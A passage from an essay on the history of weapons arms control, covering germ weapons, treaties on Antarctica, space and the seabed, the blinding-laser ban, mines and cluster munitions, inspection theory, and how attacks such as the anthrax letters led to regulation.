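American and Soviet leaders disagreed about how much germ weapons were worth. American officials concluded that they were of limited use on the battlefield. Germs act slowly, the wind can carry them the wrong way, and a country with nuclear weapons did not need another means of killing on that scale. The officials also worried that continued American work would show poorer countries how to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction, which is a reason to fear the technology rather than to think it worthless. Soviet leaders evidently thought germ weapons were worth a large and illegal effort. A sceptic can explain why Washington gave them up, but would have expected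 Moscow to refuse to sign. Moscow could sign and still keep its weapons because there were no inspections.

### Antarctica, orbit and the seabed

Three treaties keep nuclear weapons out of places where no state had yet put them.

Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959, after their scientists had worked together there during an international research year. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and some of the claims overlapped. The United States called the conference partly to contain those disputes and keep the Cold War out of Antarctica. The treaty bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests. It also bans all nuclear explosions. Argentina pressed for that ban, which the United States at first resisted because it wanted to allow peaceful explosions. Any of the original parties may inspect any station at any time. The Soviet Union accepted such inspections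 in Antarctica, where it had little to hide, but refused anything comparable at home.

Weapons in orbit were a more serious prospect. By the early 1960s both superpowers could launch heavy satellites, and Soviet leaders had hinted at weapons that could strike from space. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union supported a UN resolution against placing nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made the ban binding. The treaty doesn't cover ballistic missiles, which pass through space on their way to a target, and it provides no way to inspect satellites.

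In the 1960s the Soviet Union tested a missile that would enter orbit and come down on its target before completing a full circle. This allowed it to approach the United States from the south, where there were few warning radars. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, judged that the tests did not break the treaty, since they carried no warhead and the missile did not complete an orbit. The Soviet Union deployed the system from 1969 until the early 1980s.

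The seabed treaty began with a 1967 speech to the United Nations by Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador, who wanted to reserve the ocean floor for peaceful purposes. The Soviet Union proposed banning all military use. The United States refused because it relied on listening devices on the seabed to track Soviet submarines. The compromise, which opened for signature in February 1971, bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction on the seabed more than 12 miles from the coast, and it does not restrict the movement of submarines carrying nuclear missiles.

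The sceptics have a strong argument in all three places, because the superpowers gave up only poor locations for their weapons. A missile fixed to the seabed would be harder to maintain and easier to find than one in a submarine. A bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times and costs far more than a missile on the ground. Antarctica is a long way from any target.

Still, a poor location for weapons can become attractive. In 2024 the United States said Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon to be placed in orbit. Russia denied it, then vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the 1967 ban. Satellites are far more valuable targets now than they were in 1967, so the ban may be seriously tested for the first time.

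### Blinding lasers, 1986 to 1995

Armies have used lasers to measure the distance to targets since the mid-1960s, and later began using them to guide bombs. These lasers can also damage the retina. In the 1970s American manufacturers began to develop lasers as weapons against sights, sensors and eyes. Peters (1996), in *Blinding Laser Weapons*, cites an estimate that the United States had spent more than $400 million on such weapons by 1995 without fully fielding any system.

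Whether anyone had used a blinding laser weapon before the ban depends on what counts as one. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, reported that two American systems were sent to the Gulf War in 1991 but were not used. Peters, who represented the group at the treaty talks, mentions at least two Americans who suffered laser injuries in that war. Ratnasabapathy describes a soldier blinded by a flash from an Iraqi bunker while he was looking through a rangefinder. The ICRC called him one of the first known victims of a blinding laser weapon, but an ordinary rangefinder could have caused the same injury. The claim that the ban came before any use therefore rests on counting only lasers built to blind, rather than all lasers that can.

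After the failed Swedish and Swiss proposal of 1986, the ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 to gather evidence. Doswald-Beck explains that one meeting compared blindness with other battlefield injuries because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to blind a soldier than to kill him. Peters answers that this is a false choice, because conventional weapons such as rifles kill only about a quarter of their casualties. About half of all wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, but blinded soldiers never do.

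The campaign against blinding lasers got its opportunity from public anger about land mines, which led France in 1993 to ask for a conference to review the CCW, the 1980 treaty on conventional weapons. Sweden pressed hard until the conference's mandate also allowed for new weapons. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol on blinding lasers and only the United States opposed having one at all. The conference was likely to require consensus, so the United States alone could have blocked the protocol.

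That spring a Chinese company, Norinco, advertised a portable laser at an arms fair with a leaflet that listed injuring enemy eyes among its main uses. The U.S. Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thinks the two products helped the campaign, because officials who had considered such weapons a distant possibility could now see that they existed and were likely to spread. An essay on the ICRC's law and policy blog similarly concludes that the ban succeeded only once the weapon looked viable.

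American policy changed within a few months. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser weapon programmes. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, to support a ban. The military nevertheless awarded a $16.8 million contract for the first rifle lasers on 31 August, as part of a plan to buy about 2,500. The next day, Perry announced that his department would prohibit lasers designed to cause permanent blindness and would support a treaty. The department cancelled the rifle laser on 5 October, and the conference adopted the protocol on 13 October.

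The conference's main purpose was to discuss land mines, and the chairman had set aside only four half-day sessions for blinding lasers. The talks on mines broke down. Armies had relied on mines for decades, but only a few had any plans for blinding lasers.

American military studies had described blinding lasers as "highly effective force multipliers", and the army had planned to buy 2,500 of them, so it probably thought they were useful. Sceptics can quote Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, who later said that blinding had "no ascertainable military requirements". Peters gives some technical reasons for this view. The user needs a clear line of sight and cannot easily tell whether the beam has hit anyone, and long-range guided weapons had made the laser less important.

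An army could see a use for blinding lasers and still prefer that nobody had them, because its enemies might get them too. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* recalls a warning from the ICRC's experts that rich countries would keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most. The weapons were light and cheap, and the U.S. Marine Corps was already worried about its own troops' eyes.

The negotiators also protected the lasers that armies valued most. The protocol covers laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind the naked eye permanently, and it exempts blindness caused incidentally by legitimate uses such as range-finding. Ten states wanted to ban production as well. Four states objected that this would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them.

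Within three weeks, a U.S. Army legal memorandum argued that the protocol banned only mass blinding, not the blinding of individual soldiers. Perry rejected that interpretation in May 1996. According to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, 110 states had joined the protocol by July 2024.

In a memorandum supporting a similar ban on autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch suggests that stigma may help explain why no one, including states outside the treaty, has produced or used blinding lasers. Peters counts at least five American systems that had reached the prototype stage, so "produced" is too strong. The absence of confirmed use is better evidence of stigma's effect, though the weapon's limitations may also partly explain it.

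### Borrowed horror and failed law

People who want to ban a weapon before its first use have no photographs or survivors to show what it does. They can only predict the harm, and governments that want the weapon can dismiss the prediction as exaggerated. Scholars who have compared the histories of explosive bullets, bombing and blinding lasers argue that early campaigners must create the shock that a real attack would have caused. They usually do this by comparing the weapon to something people already find abhorrent.

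The campaign against blinding lasers openly compared them with poison gas. In September 1994 the ICRC published an eight-page brochure called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Few officials could picture a laser injury, but they were familiar with gas casualties. Opponents of the dum-dum bullet had likewise compared it with the exploding bullet, which was already illegal. This technique requires an older horror that resembles the new danger, and campaigners who stretch the comparison too far will lose the officials they are trying to persuade.

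The same scholars argue that early law can be worth having even when it fails. They think people should judge an early limit both by whether it restrained the weapon and by what later governments built on it. Rules on weapons seldom disappear once states have agreed to them, and negotiators who face a new weapon look for an existing rule to extend.

Bullets provide the best evidence that an early limit on one weapon can influence later limits on others. The Hague declarations of 1899 on balloons, gas and expanding bullets all refer in their preambles to the St Petersburg declaration, as lagen.nu notes. That declaration's principle, that weapons should not cause unnecessary suffering, also underlies the 1980 ban on fragments invisible to X-rays. British ministers felt pressure from the St Petersburg declaration while they were still trying to defend expanding bullets.

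The evidence is thinner for bombing. France justified its first large air raid on German factories, in 1915, by saying that they made poison gas, which suggests that bombing still needed justification. In the 1930s the League of Nations cited the unadopted rules of 1923 when it condemned the bombing of Spain and China. A Tokyo court treated the same rules as customary law in 1963, in a case about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But none of this protected the cities, and the destruction of the Second World War could have led to the rules of 1977 even without the limits set in 1899.

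The argument is also hard to disprove, because an early ban counts as a success if it works and as a foundation for later bans if it fails. A proper test would compare weapons that had a failed early ban with similar weapons that had none, but there are few such pairs. Weak agreements can also do damage if governments use them to deflect pressure for stronger ones. The 1925 Geneva Protocol's ban on germ weapons is a clearer case than the early limits on bombing of a failure that later governments built on. It did not stop Japan from using germ weapons, but the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention cites the protocol in its preamble and bans possession of these weapons, whose use the protocol had already forbidden.

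## Why most limits came after wartime use

Scharre and Lamberth's list contains 39 limits with usable dates, and 26 of them came after someone had used the weapon in war. The delay varied widely. States banned hostile weather modification about 10 years after its first major use, and cluster munitions 65 years after theirs.

| Technology | First major use | Control | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
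| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 23 |
| Weather modification | 1967 | Environmental Modification Convention, 1977 | 10 |
| Anti-personnel mines | 1939–45 | Limits on use under the CCW, 1980 | 35–41 |
| Anti-personnel mines | 1939–45 | Mine Ban Convention, 1997 | 52–58 |
| Cluster munitions | 1943 | Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | 65 |

Some of the starting dates are debatable. Soldiers buried explosive traps in the American Civil War, but anti-personnel mines became standard equipment only in the Second World War. For cluster munitions, the delay is 44 years if counted from the start of the American bombing of Laos in 1964 rather than from 1943, when German aircraft scattered small bombs over the English port of Grimsby.

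People often proposed controls early, but governments then spent years or decades failing to agree on them.

### Nuclear weapons

Some physicists had tried to keep fission research secret before the bomb existed, but the first formal plan for international control came ten months after Hiroshima. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would hold a worldwide monopoly on the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, license everything else, and carry out inspections. He took most of the plan from the Acheson-Lilienthal report, named after two American officials, which left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. According to OSTI's *international control*, a history from the U.S. Department of Energy, Baruch added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member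 of the Security Council could veto.

The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Atomic Archive's *The Beginnings of the Cold War* explains that the plan would have stopped the Soviet bomb programme and left the United States with decisive superiority until negotiators had worked out the details. Moscow wanted the United States to destroy its bombs before any inspectors started work.

According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), Zaidi and Dafoe found that between 1944 and 1951 influential people seriously considered proposals that would normally have looked naive. The bomb had created an opportunity for new policy, but that opportunity ended without an agreement as the Cold War began.

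The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was much less ambitious. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 30,000 by 1968, by which time the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had also tested their own. The treaty let those five states keep their weapons and asked all others never to acquire any. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, would inspect the other states' civilian plants. Hatz reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the bomb's spread. If they are right, Hiroshima explains why people wanted a treaty, but the treaty's timing depended on this later change in the superpowers' interests.

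Controls on nuclear exports came faster. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Nobody died, but the test showed that importers could misuse civilian technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why was the NSG created?* gives the test as the reason the main exporters began to meet. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* adds that Kissinger, the American secretary of state, approved secret talks to form the group while suppliers were competing harder to sell reactors. The exporters published their guidelines in 1978, four years after the test.

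The Nuclear Suppliers Group then stopped meeting regularly until 1991, according to its *What are the NSG Guidelines?*. In 1992 it extended its guidelines to dual-use goods, after discovering how close Iraq had come to building a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* describes both the original and the dual-use guidelines as responses to shocks of this kind. The group could move quickly partly because its guidelines are not binding and it began with only seven countries.

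### Weather modification

From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to lengthen the rainy season and muddy enemy supply routes. The programme was secret until journalists exposed it. The U.S. Senate called for a treaty in 1973, and in 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts. The UN General Assembly approved the text in December 1976, and states began signing it in May 1977.

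The convention forbids changing the environment for hostile purposes if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". This wording arguably permits small-scale rainmaking. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the superpowers have vetoes.

No one could show that the extra rain had killed anyone, or even that much extra rain had fallen. The public learned only that a government had been willing to try. That was enough to bring about a treaty because the technique had achieved so little that neither superpower lost much by giving it up.

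### Land mines and cluster munitions

Mines and unexploded cluster bomblets keep killing civilians long after a war ends. Watts traces the campaigns against both weapons to the late 1960s and early 1970s. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricted mines in 1980 but did not ban them, and its review conference failed to agree on much more in 1995. Canada then invited governments to negotiate a ban outside the CCW, where no single state could block it. Governments adopted the Mine Ban Convention in September 1997. The United States was among the first to promote a ban but did not join the convention. The legal scholar Crootof (2015) thinks it might have joined if the other states had accepted certain exceptions.

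Norway and other governments used the same approach against cluster munitions in the Oslo Process, which began in 2007 and produced a treaty in 2008. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways in which this process differed from the CCW. States had to commit to a shared goal before talks began, they set a two-year deadline, they could decide by vote, and campaign groups took part alongside governments.

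Negotiating the Convention on Cluster Munitions outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) made an agreement possible because the states that most needed to join could no longer veto it. More than a hundred states have joined the treaty, but the United States, Russia and China have not. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States sent some to Ukraine in 2023. Tefera and colleagues say that using these weapons now damages the user's reputation in a way it did not before the treaty, but they do not measure the damage.

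### What use supplied and what delay cost

Once a weapon has caused harm, governments can no longer dismiss the harm as speculation. Survivors can testify and doctors can describe the wounds. Campaigners can also show how little the weapon achieves militarily. Watts notes that recent campaigns have published detailed studies of effectiveness, including the share of cluster bomblets that fail to explode.

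Experience with a weapon also helps people write the rules for it. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the treaties on mines and cluster munitions look like simple bans but have complicated exceptions in their definitions. The mine treaty, for example, exempts anti-tank mines fitted with devices that explode when someone tampers with them. Negotiators could draft these exceptions because they knew the weapons well. People writing rules for a new weapon can rarely predict such details, so Scharre and Lamberth advise them to restrict what the weapon is intended to do, as the blinding laser protocol does.

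Treaties, like wartime use, can create some of the stigma they later depend on. Crootof notes that many people credit the Mine Ban Convention itself with making mines less acceptable. She adds that military manuals now tend to condemn biological weapons as indiscriminate rather than just as illegal. A treaty could have this effect before a weapon's first use as well as after.

In *Emerging Technologies and LOAC Signaling* (LOAC is the law of armed conflict), Jensen (2015) goes further and argues that states should usually wait. In his view, states generally banned weapons only after they had used them and had time to judge whether they could do so lawfully. Until then, he argues, weapon designers can take guidance from existing rules against attacking civilians or causing needless suffering. He counts balloons and aeroplanes among the weapons for which warnings of catastrophe proved "ill-founded".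 That judgement is hard to accept after the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Existing law may have set limits for air forces, but it did not prevent the bombing.

Delay also gives armies time to build stockpiles, train with a weapon and write it into their plans. Watts finds that the states with the largest investments in mines and cluster munitions, especially the United States, Russia and China, have most resisted bans on them. The growth of the American nuclear arsenal from nine bombs to 30,000 had a similar effect, as diplomats went from discussing in 1946 whether any country should have nuclear weapons to discussing by 1968 how to stop a sixth from getting them.

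Belonging to a weapons treaty is riskier for states whose powerful neighbours have not joined. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty on 6 March 2025, the first time any state had withdrawn from a humanitarian arms control treaty, according to SIPRI's *Conventional arms control and the regulation of inhumane weapons*. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland then announced they would leave the mine treaty, citing the security threat from Russia's war in Ukraine. The withdrawals of the three Baltic states took effect on 27 December 2025, and the other two followed in January and February 2026. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and Russia had never joined either treaty.

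### The weapon's own traits

Watts looks for an explanation in the weapons themselves. He identifies six traits that affect whether states will accept limits:

- **Effectiveness.** States resist limits on weapons that win wars or that reach enemies who were previously safe, as aircraft and submarines did.
- **Novelty.** The record is mixed. States accepted early limits on gas and bombing but resisted them on submarines.
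- **Deployment.** Weapons that armies have not yet adopted are easier to limit.
- **Medical compatibility.** States are readier to ban weapons whose wounds field hospitals cannot treat, such as fragments invisible to X-rays.
- **Disruptiveness.** Powerful states often try to suppress weapons that threaten their position, and they usually fail.
- **Notoriety.** Public disgust makes a limit more likely.

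Watts's list implies a theory of timing, though he does not offer one himself. Armies deploy a weapon more widely once it proves useful, which makes a ban harder. Its notoriety usually grows later, as victims and campaigners become visible, and this makes a ban easier. Limits should therefore be most common before armies adopt a weapon or long after. Mines fit this pattern well. Armies adopted them in the 1940s, campaigners spent about 25 years making them notorious, and the ban came in 1997.

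The Non-Proliferation Treaty fits Watts's list worst. Nuclear weapons are the most effective and disruptive weapons ever built, and he calls them "remarkably regulation resistant". Yet almost every state has promised not to acquire them, and only nine have them today. Watts could reply that he is explaining rules on the conduct of war, and that when he wrote in 2015, no such rule specifically forbade using nuclear weapons. The treaty also mainly restricted states that had not deployed any, which supports his point about deployment.

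Crootof asks the narrower question of why some bans succeed, and she lists eight traits that help. A ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, is not very effective, or does a job that armies can do another way. It also helps if the ban is clear and narrow, if an earlier rule covered something similar, if the public cares, or if enough of the important states are committed. She considers some of these traits much weaker than others. Campaigners describe nearly every weapon as cruel, for instance, so the description barely helps predict a ban.

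She finds that most failed bans concerned weapons that were both extremely effective and unique in what they could do. This suggests acting either before a weapon has proved useful, because states are reluctant to give it up afterwards, or when a substitute arrives. However, earlier rules and public concern take time to develop, which favours later bans. The traits she identifies therefore support both early and later bans, and she does not say how much weight each trait deserves.

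Poison gas is the hardest case for her list, as she acknowledges. Armies had relied heavily on gas in the First World War, so it should have been difficult to give up in 1925. Whether it is an exception depends on how effective gas was, and scholars disagree. Crootof says it proved useful in many situations, while Watts says it never offered enough advantage to count as effective. Scharre and Lamberth stress that the mere threat of gas forces soldiers to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot. If experts still can't agree about gas a century later, a government would struggle to use effectiveness to predict whether states will give up a new weapon. People may also reason in a circle, concluding that a weapon was ineffective from the fact that states agreed to ban it.

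Crootof wrote in 2015 that a ban on nuclear weapons seemed out of reach. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt one, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined. By her standard, a ban can hardly count as a success if the states that have the weapon reject it.

### Desirability and feasibility

Scharre and Lamberth build on both lists and reduce them to two questions. The first is how much states want a limit, which depends on the weapon's military value and how horrible they think it is. The second is whether a limit would work, which depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armies can obey it in combat, whether states can check on each other, and how many states have to agree.

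Until a weapon is used, people can only guess how useful and how horrible it will be. Its use provides evidence, which can strengthen or weaken the case for a ban. Gas proved horrible in the First World War but did not win wars, and a ban followed. After Hiroshima showed that nuclear weapons were both more horrible than gas and decisive, there was no comparable ban. The theory therefore predicts late limits on weapons whose use reveals more horror than advantage, and no ban on weapons that prove decisive.

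Feasibility also changes over time. It usually falls as a weapon spreads, because more states have to agree. But in Scharre and Lamberth's view, fear of retaliation keeps states to their promises. That fear is weak while only one state has the weapon, which helps to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, but signed several treaties after both had large arsenals. Rivals may be unable to agree on a limit until they are about equally dangerous to each other.

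The bans on mines and cluster munitions fit the theory worst. They needed many states, they have complicated definitions, and neither has a formal inspection regime. Their members also gave up weapons that possible enemies kept. Scharre and Lamberth accept that the two bans depart from their rule about simplicity, and suggest that the drafters put the exceptions in the fine print so that a total ban could still stigmatize the weapons. The lack of reciprocity is a larger problem for the theory. Members accepted it for years, perhaps because few of them expected to fight a neighbour that still used mines. When five of them began to think such a war was possible, they left, as the theory would predict.

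### Inspections that reveal too much

Rivals could often save money and reduce danger by agreeing to arm less, but inspectors looking for banned weapons also learn where a country is weak. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find that fear of cheating, the usual explanation for why rivals don't agree, is incomplete, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere. A workable agreement needs enough inspection to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to exploit what it has learned.

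Their model has one state that might arm secretly and another that watches it. In each period, a secret programme succeeds with probability λ. If it doesn't succeed, the other side detects it with probability τ. Success also gives the programme away, so the total chance of exposure is λ + τ(1 − λ). If λ is 10 percent and τ is 50 percent, the chance is 55 percent. The first state will keep its promise if

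δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is the value the agreement saves by avoiding an arms race or war, and G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than after being punished. The programme costs k, and δ measures how much states care about the future. The left side is the largest reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

The inequality sets a minimum for τ, the quality of the monitoring, and the danger of exposing secrets sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible, even though both states would be better off with one. If spies and satellites already meet the minimum, the states can agree without inspections.

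Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three periods that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspections because spies could easily see ships that large under construction. They did not limit aircraft. Factories that made airliners could switch to bombers, so checking a limit on aircraft would have required inspectors, and Britain refused them for fear of revealing how low its military stocks had fallen.

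In Iraq in the 1990s, one security office was responsible both for hiding weapons programmes and for keeping Saddam Hussein alive. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and was helping his opponents. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors at Saddam's palaces. American officials took the obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

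The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how better inspection methods can make an agreement possible. The United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The two sides settled on narrower inspections. At one missile plant, a sensor could detect whether a missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

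If Coe and Vaynman are right, states agree to limits when monitoring improves or when they have less to hide, whether or not anyone has used the weapon. In her 2026 book, Vaynman adds that domestic uncertainty caused by a new leader or social unrest can also make agreements possible, according to New Books Network's summary, *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. The missile treaty would fit, since Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power two years earlier.

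### Telling military from civilian uses

Almost every technology has some civilian use, so dual use alone cannot explain why states limit some technologies and not others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) classify 24 technologies by how easily an observer can tell military versions from civilian ones and by how widely armies and businesses use them. Wide use matters because inspectors of a common technology see many things that have nothing to do with the agreement. Some of the technologies changed category over time.

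| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970: few obstacles | Warships, aircraft: agreements with little or no inspection |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970: a "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

Nuclear technology shows why the number of uses matters. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so only on-site inspectors can tell which it is doing. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of a country's economy and army, so inspectors learn little there about anything else. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. They also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, giving it less reason to attack.

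A technology's category can change in either direction. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze of long-range missiles, partly because civilian space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s military missiles were in underground silos and space rockets had grown much larger, and the two governments agreed to limit the missiles without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the shift to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that a 1971 American intelligence estimate stressed the visible differences between missiles and space rockets rather than improvements in the satellites.

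Waiting made an agreement easier to reach for missiles but harder for satellites. In the 1960s satellites did a few specialized jobs, and governments were able to ban nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967 without inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and both armed forces and companies had come to depend on satellites. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. The theory therefore supports limiting a technology early when its civilian uses are about to multiply, and waiting when its military version is becoming more distinct.

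The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the hardest case for both theories to explain. Laboratories that make vaccines can make weapons, the equipment is common, and a secret programme is hard to detect from outside. States signed the treaty with no inspectors, although by this reasoning they should not have reached an agreement at all. Vaynman and Volpe answer that the lack of verification made it a flawed agreement, and the secret Soviet programme supports their view. Their answer explains why the treaty worked badly, but it leaves open why states signed it.

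Neither theory explains the date of the mine ban. Mines were about as easy to hide in 1997 as in 1980, but by then the public knew more about their victims, and more governments were willing to ban mines without the great powers. The theories about inspection are more useful for agreements between military rivals, where cheating could decide a war, than for humanitarian bans on weapons that rarely decide one.

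### Oversight in 128 agreements

Tefera and colleagues sorted the 128 agreements in the database of Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body checks what states do. At the second, states report on themselves, and at the third, they can only raise concerns with one another. The largest group, nearly 40 percent of the agreements, has no oversight.

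Tefera and colleagues call this a fragile political choice, which may be too harsh for some of the agreements. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspectors either, yet they restrained the building of large warships for more than a decade because battleships were easy to count. An agreement without oversight is weak mainly when violations are easy to hide, as with germ weapons.

States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Several older agreements have ended since then. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 2019, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

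Tefera and colleagues argue that verification requires rivals to trust each other when both are highly vulnerable, and that the years around the end of the Cold War met this condition. A count of agreements by decade cannot prove this, because many other things changed in those years, but it is evidence against the idea that states accept inspectors because of recent harm. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 followed recent gas attacks, but the START treaty of 1991 dealt with weapons that no one had used in war for 46 years.

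## Attacks and accidents that did and did not lead to controls

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted anthrax bacteria to American news offices and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill, a toll just short of a mass-casualty event. Within nine months, Congress passed strict rules on who may hold dangerous pathogens. In 1995, a fertiliser bomb in Oklahoma City killed 168 people, but as of September 2025 the federal government had still not finished a rule on who may buy the fertiliser.

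Rules followed more quickly after the less deadly of these two disasters. Other attacks of the period also don't show that more deaths lead to faster rules.

| Attack | Deaths | Control that followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarin on the Tokyo subway, March 1995 | 13 | Japanese law against making or holding sarin, April 1995 | 1 month |
| Oklahoma City bombing, April 1995 | 168 | US statute on fertiliser sales, December 2007 | 12 years 8 months |
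| Anthrax letters, from September 2001 | 5 | US Bioterrorism Act, June 2002 | 9 months |
| London transport bombings, July 2005 | 52 | EU regulation on explosives precursors, January 2013 | 7 years 6 months |

The London figure leaves out the four bombers, and a fourteenth victim of the Tokyo attack died in 2020. Each delay is measured to the date the law was adopted, which makes the fertiliser statute's delay look too short, because that statute has no effect until the government issues detailed rules.

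### Anthrax and the policy window

The American political scientist John Kingdon explained sudden bursts of lawmaking with three "streams" that usually run separately, according to The Option Space, a newsletter that covers AI and international politics. The streams are a problem that people have come to see as undeniable, a workable solution that experts have ready, and a political mood that favours action. When they coincide, a policy window opens, but it may soon close. Someone, whom Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur, then has to connect the solution to the problem while politicians are paying attention.

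The first anthrax letters were postmarked 18 September 2001, a week after the attacks on New York and Washington. Members of Congress experienced the threat firsthand in October, when an aide to Senator Tom Daschle opened another letter and officials closed a Senate office building for about three months.

The United States already had some controls on dangerous pathogens before the anthrax letters of 2001. In 1995 a white supremacist named Larry Wayne Harris had ordered plague bacteria by post, using the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. He hurt nobody, but Congress responded in 1996 by ordering controls on the transfer of listed pathogens, and from 1997 laboratories had to register if they sent or received them. A laboratory that already had anthrax could still keep it without telling anyone, and Congress held a hearing on this gap in 1999. After the letters, legislators could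 extend the existing list and registration system from transfer to possession.

The final bill also met unusually little opposition, passing the House of Representatives by 425 votes to 1 and the Senate by 98 to 0. President George W. Bush signed it on 12 June 2002. The law required every laboratory holding a listed agent to register and the Justice Department to check everyone with access to such an agent.

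Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied how events put problems on the agenda. He called an event "focusing" if it was sudden and fairly rare, caused harm or raised the possibility of worse, and affected a particular place or group. Officials and the public also had to learn of it at about the same time, so that nobody could manage the news in advance. The letters fit this description closely. They were almost unprecedented, raised the possibility that a larger release could kill thousands, and reached the country's politicians and journalists directly.

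In Birkland's account, groups that want a new rule then cite the event as proof, while opposing groups try to present it as exceptional. The event has more effect where organised groups already want something specific. For example, members of Congress had argued over an oil pollution bill for more than a decade before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989. The resulting Oil Pollution Act of 1990 phased in double hulls for tankers, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of events that changed policy on various technologies.

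These theories are easy to apply too generously, because after a law passes anyone can find a problem, a proposal and a favourable mood, and conclude that a policy window must have been open. A more useful check is whether someone had written down a workable proposal before the event, as someone had for pathogens.

### The unfinished fertiliser rule

The bomb that destroyed the federal building in Oklahoma City on 19 April 1995 killed 168 people, including 19 children, and injured several hundred, according to the FBI's *Oklahoma City Bombing*. Few events fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event better. The bomb's main explosive was ammonium nitrate, which farmers use as fertilizer and mining companies use for blasting.

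Congress acted within about a year of the bombing. The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of April 1996 limited prisoners' appeals, which many legislators had wanted to do long before the attack, and included the rule on pathogen transfers. A fertiliser bomb thus helped bring about federal controls on pathogens, for which a simple proposal was available, but not on fertiliser.

Congress ordered studies of explosives. The *Progress Report* from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), which polices explosives, describes work the bureau commissioned from the National Academy of Sciences and a fertiliser research centre. The questions included whether manufacturers could add particles that would let investigators trace an explosive, and whether they could make common ingredients inert. Neither question had an easy answer, and chemists had no additive that reliably prevented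 the fertiliser from exploding.

In 1998, the National Academies committee reported a wide range of possible controls and proposed scaling them to the severity of the threat, with the most burdensome measures waiting until bombings became worse. This was a sensible way to limit the burden of controls, but it also meant that Congress received options to hold in reserve three years after the attack, when public attention had largely moved on.

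Congress passed a statute on fertiliser sales in December 2007. It gave the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) six months to propose a rule and a year to finish it, according to PolicyRisk's *Deadlines for Regulations*. DHS missed both deadlines. It asked for initial comments in October 2008 and published a full proposal, *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program*, in August 2011.

Under that proposal, buyers and sellers would apply for a registration number, and officials would check each applicant against the government's terrorist screening database. According to CISA's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* (CISA handles chemical security for DHS), a seller would have to refuse anyone without a valid number and photo identification, unless the person was an authorised agent of someone who had both. Businesses would also report thefts and keep records of every transaction for two years.

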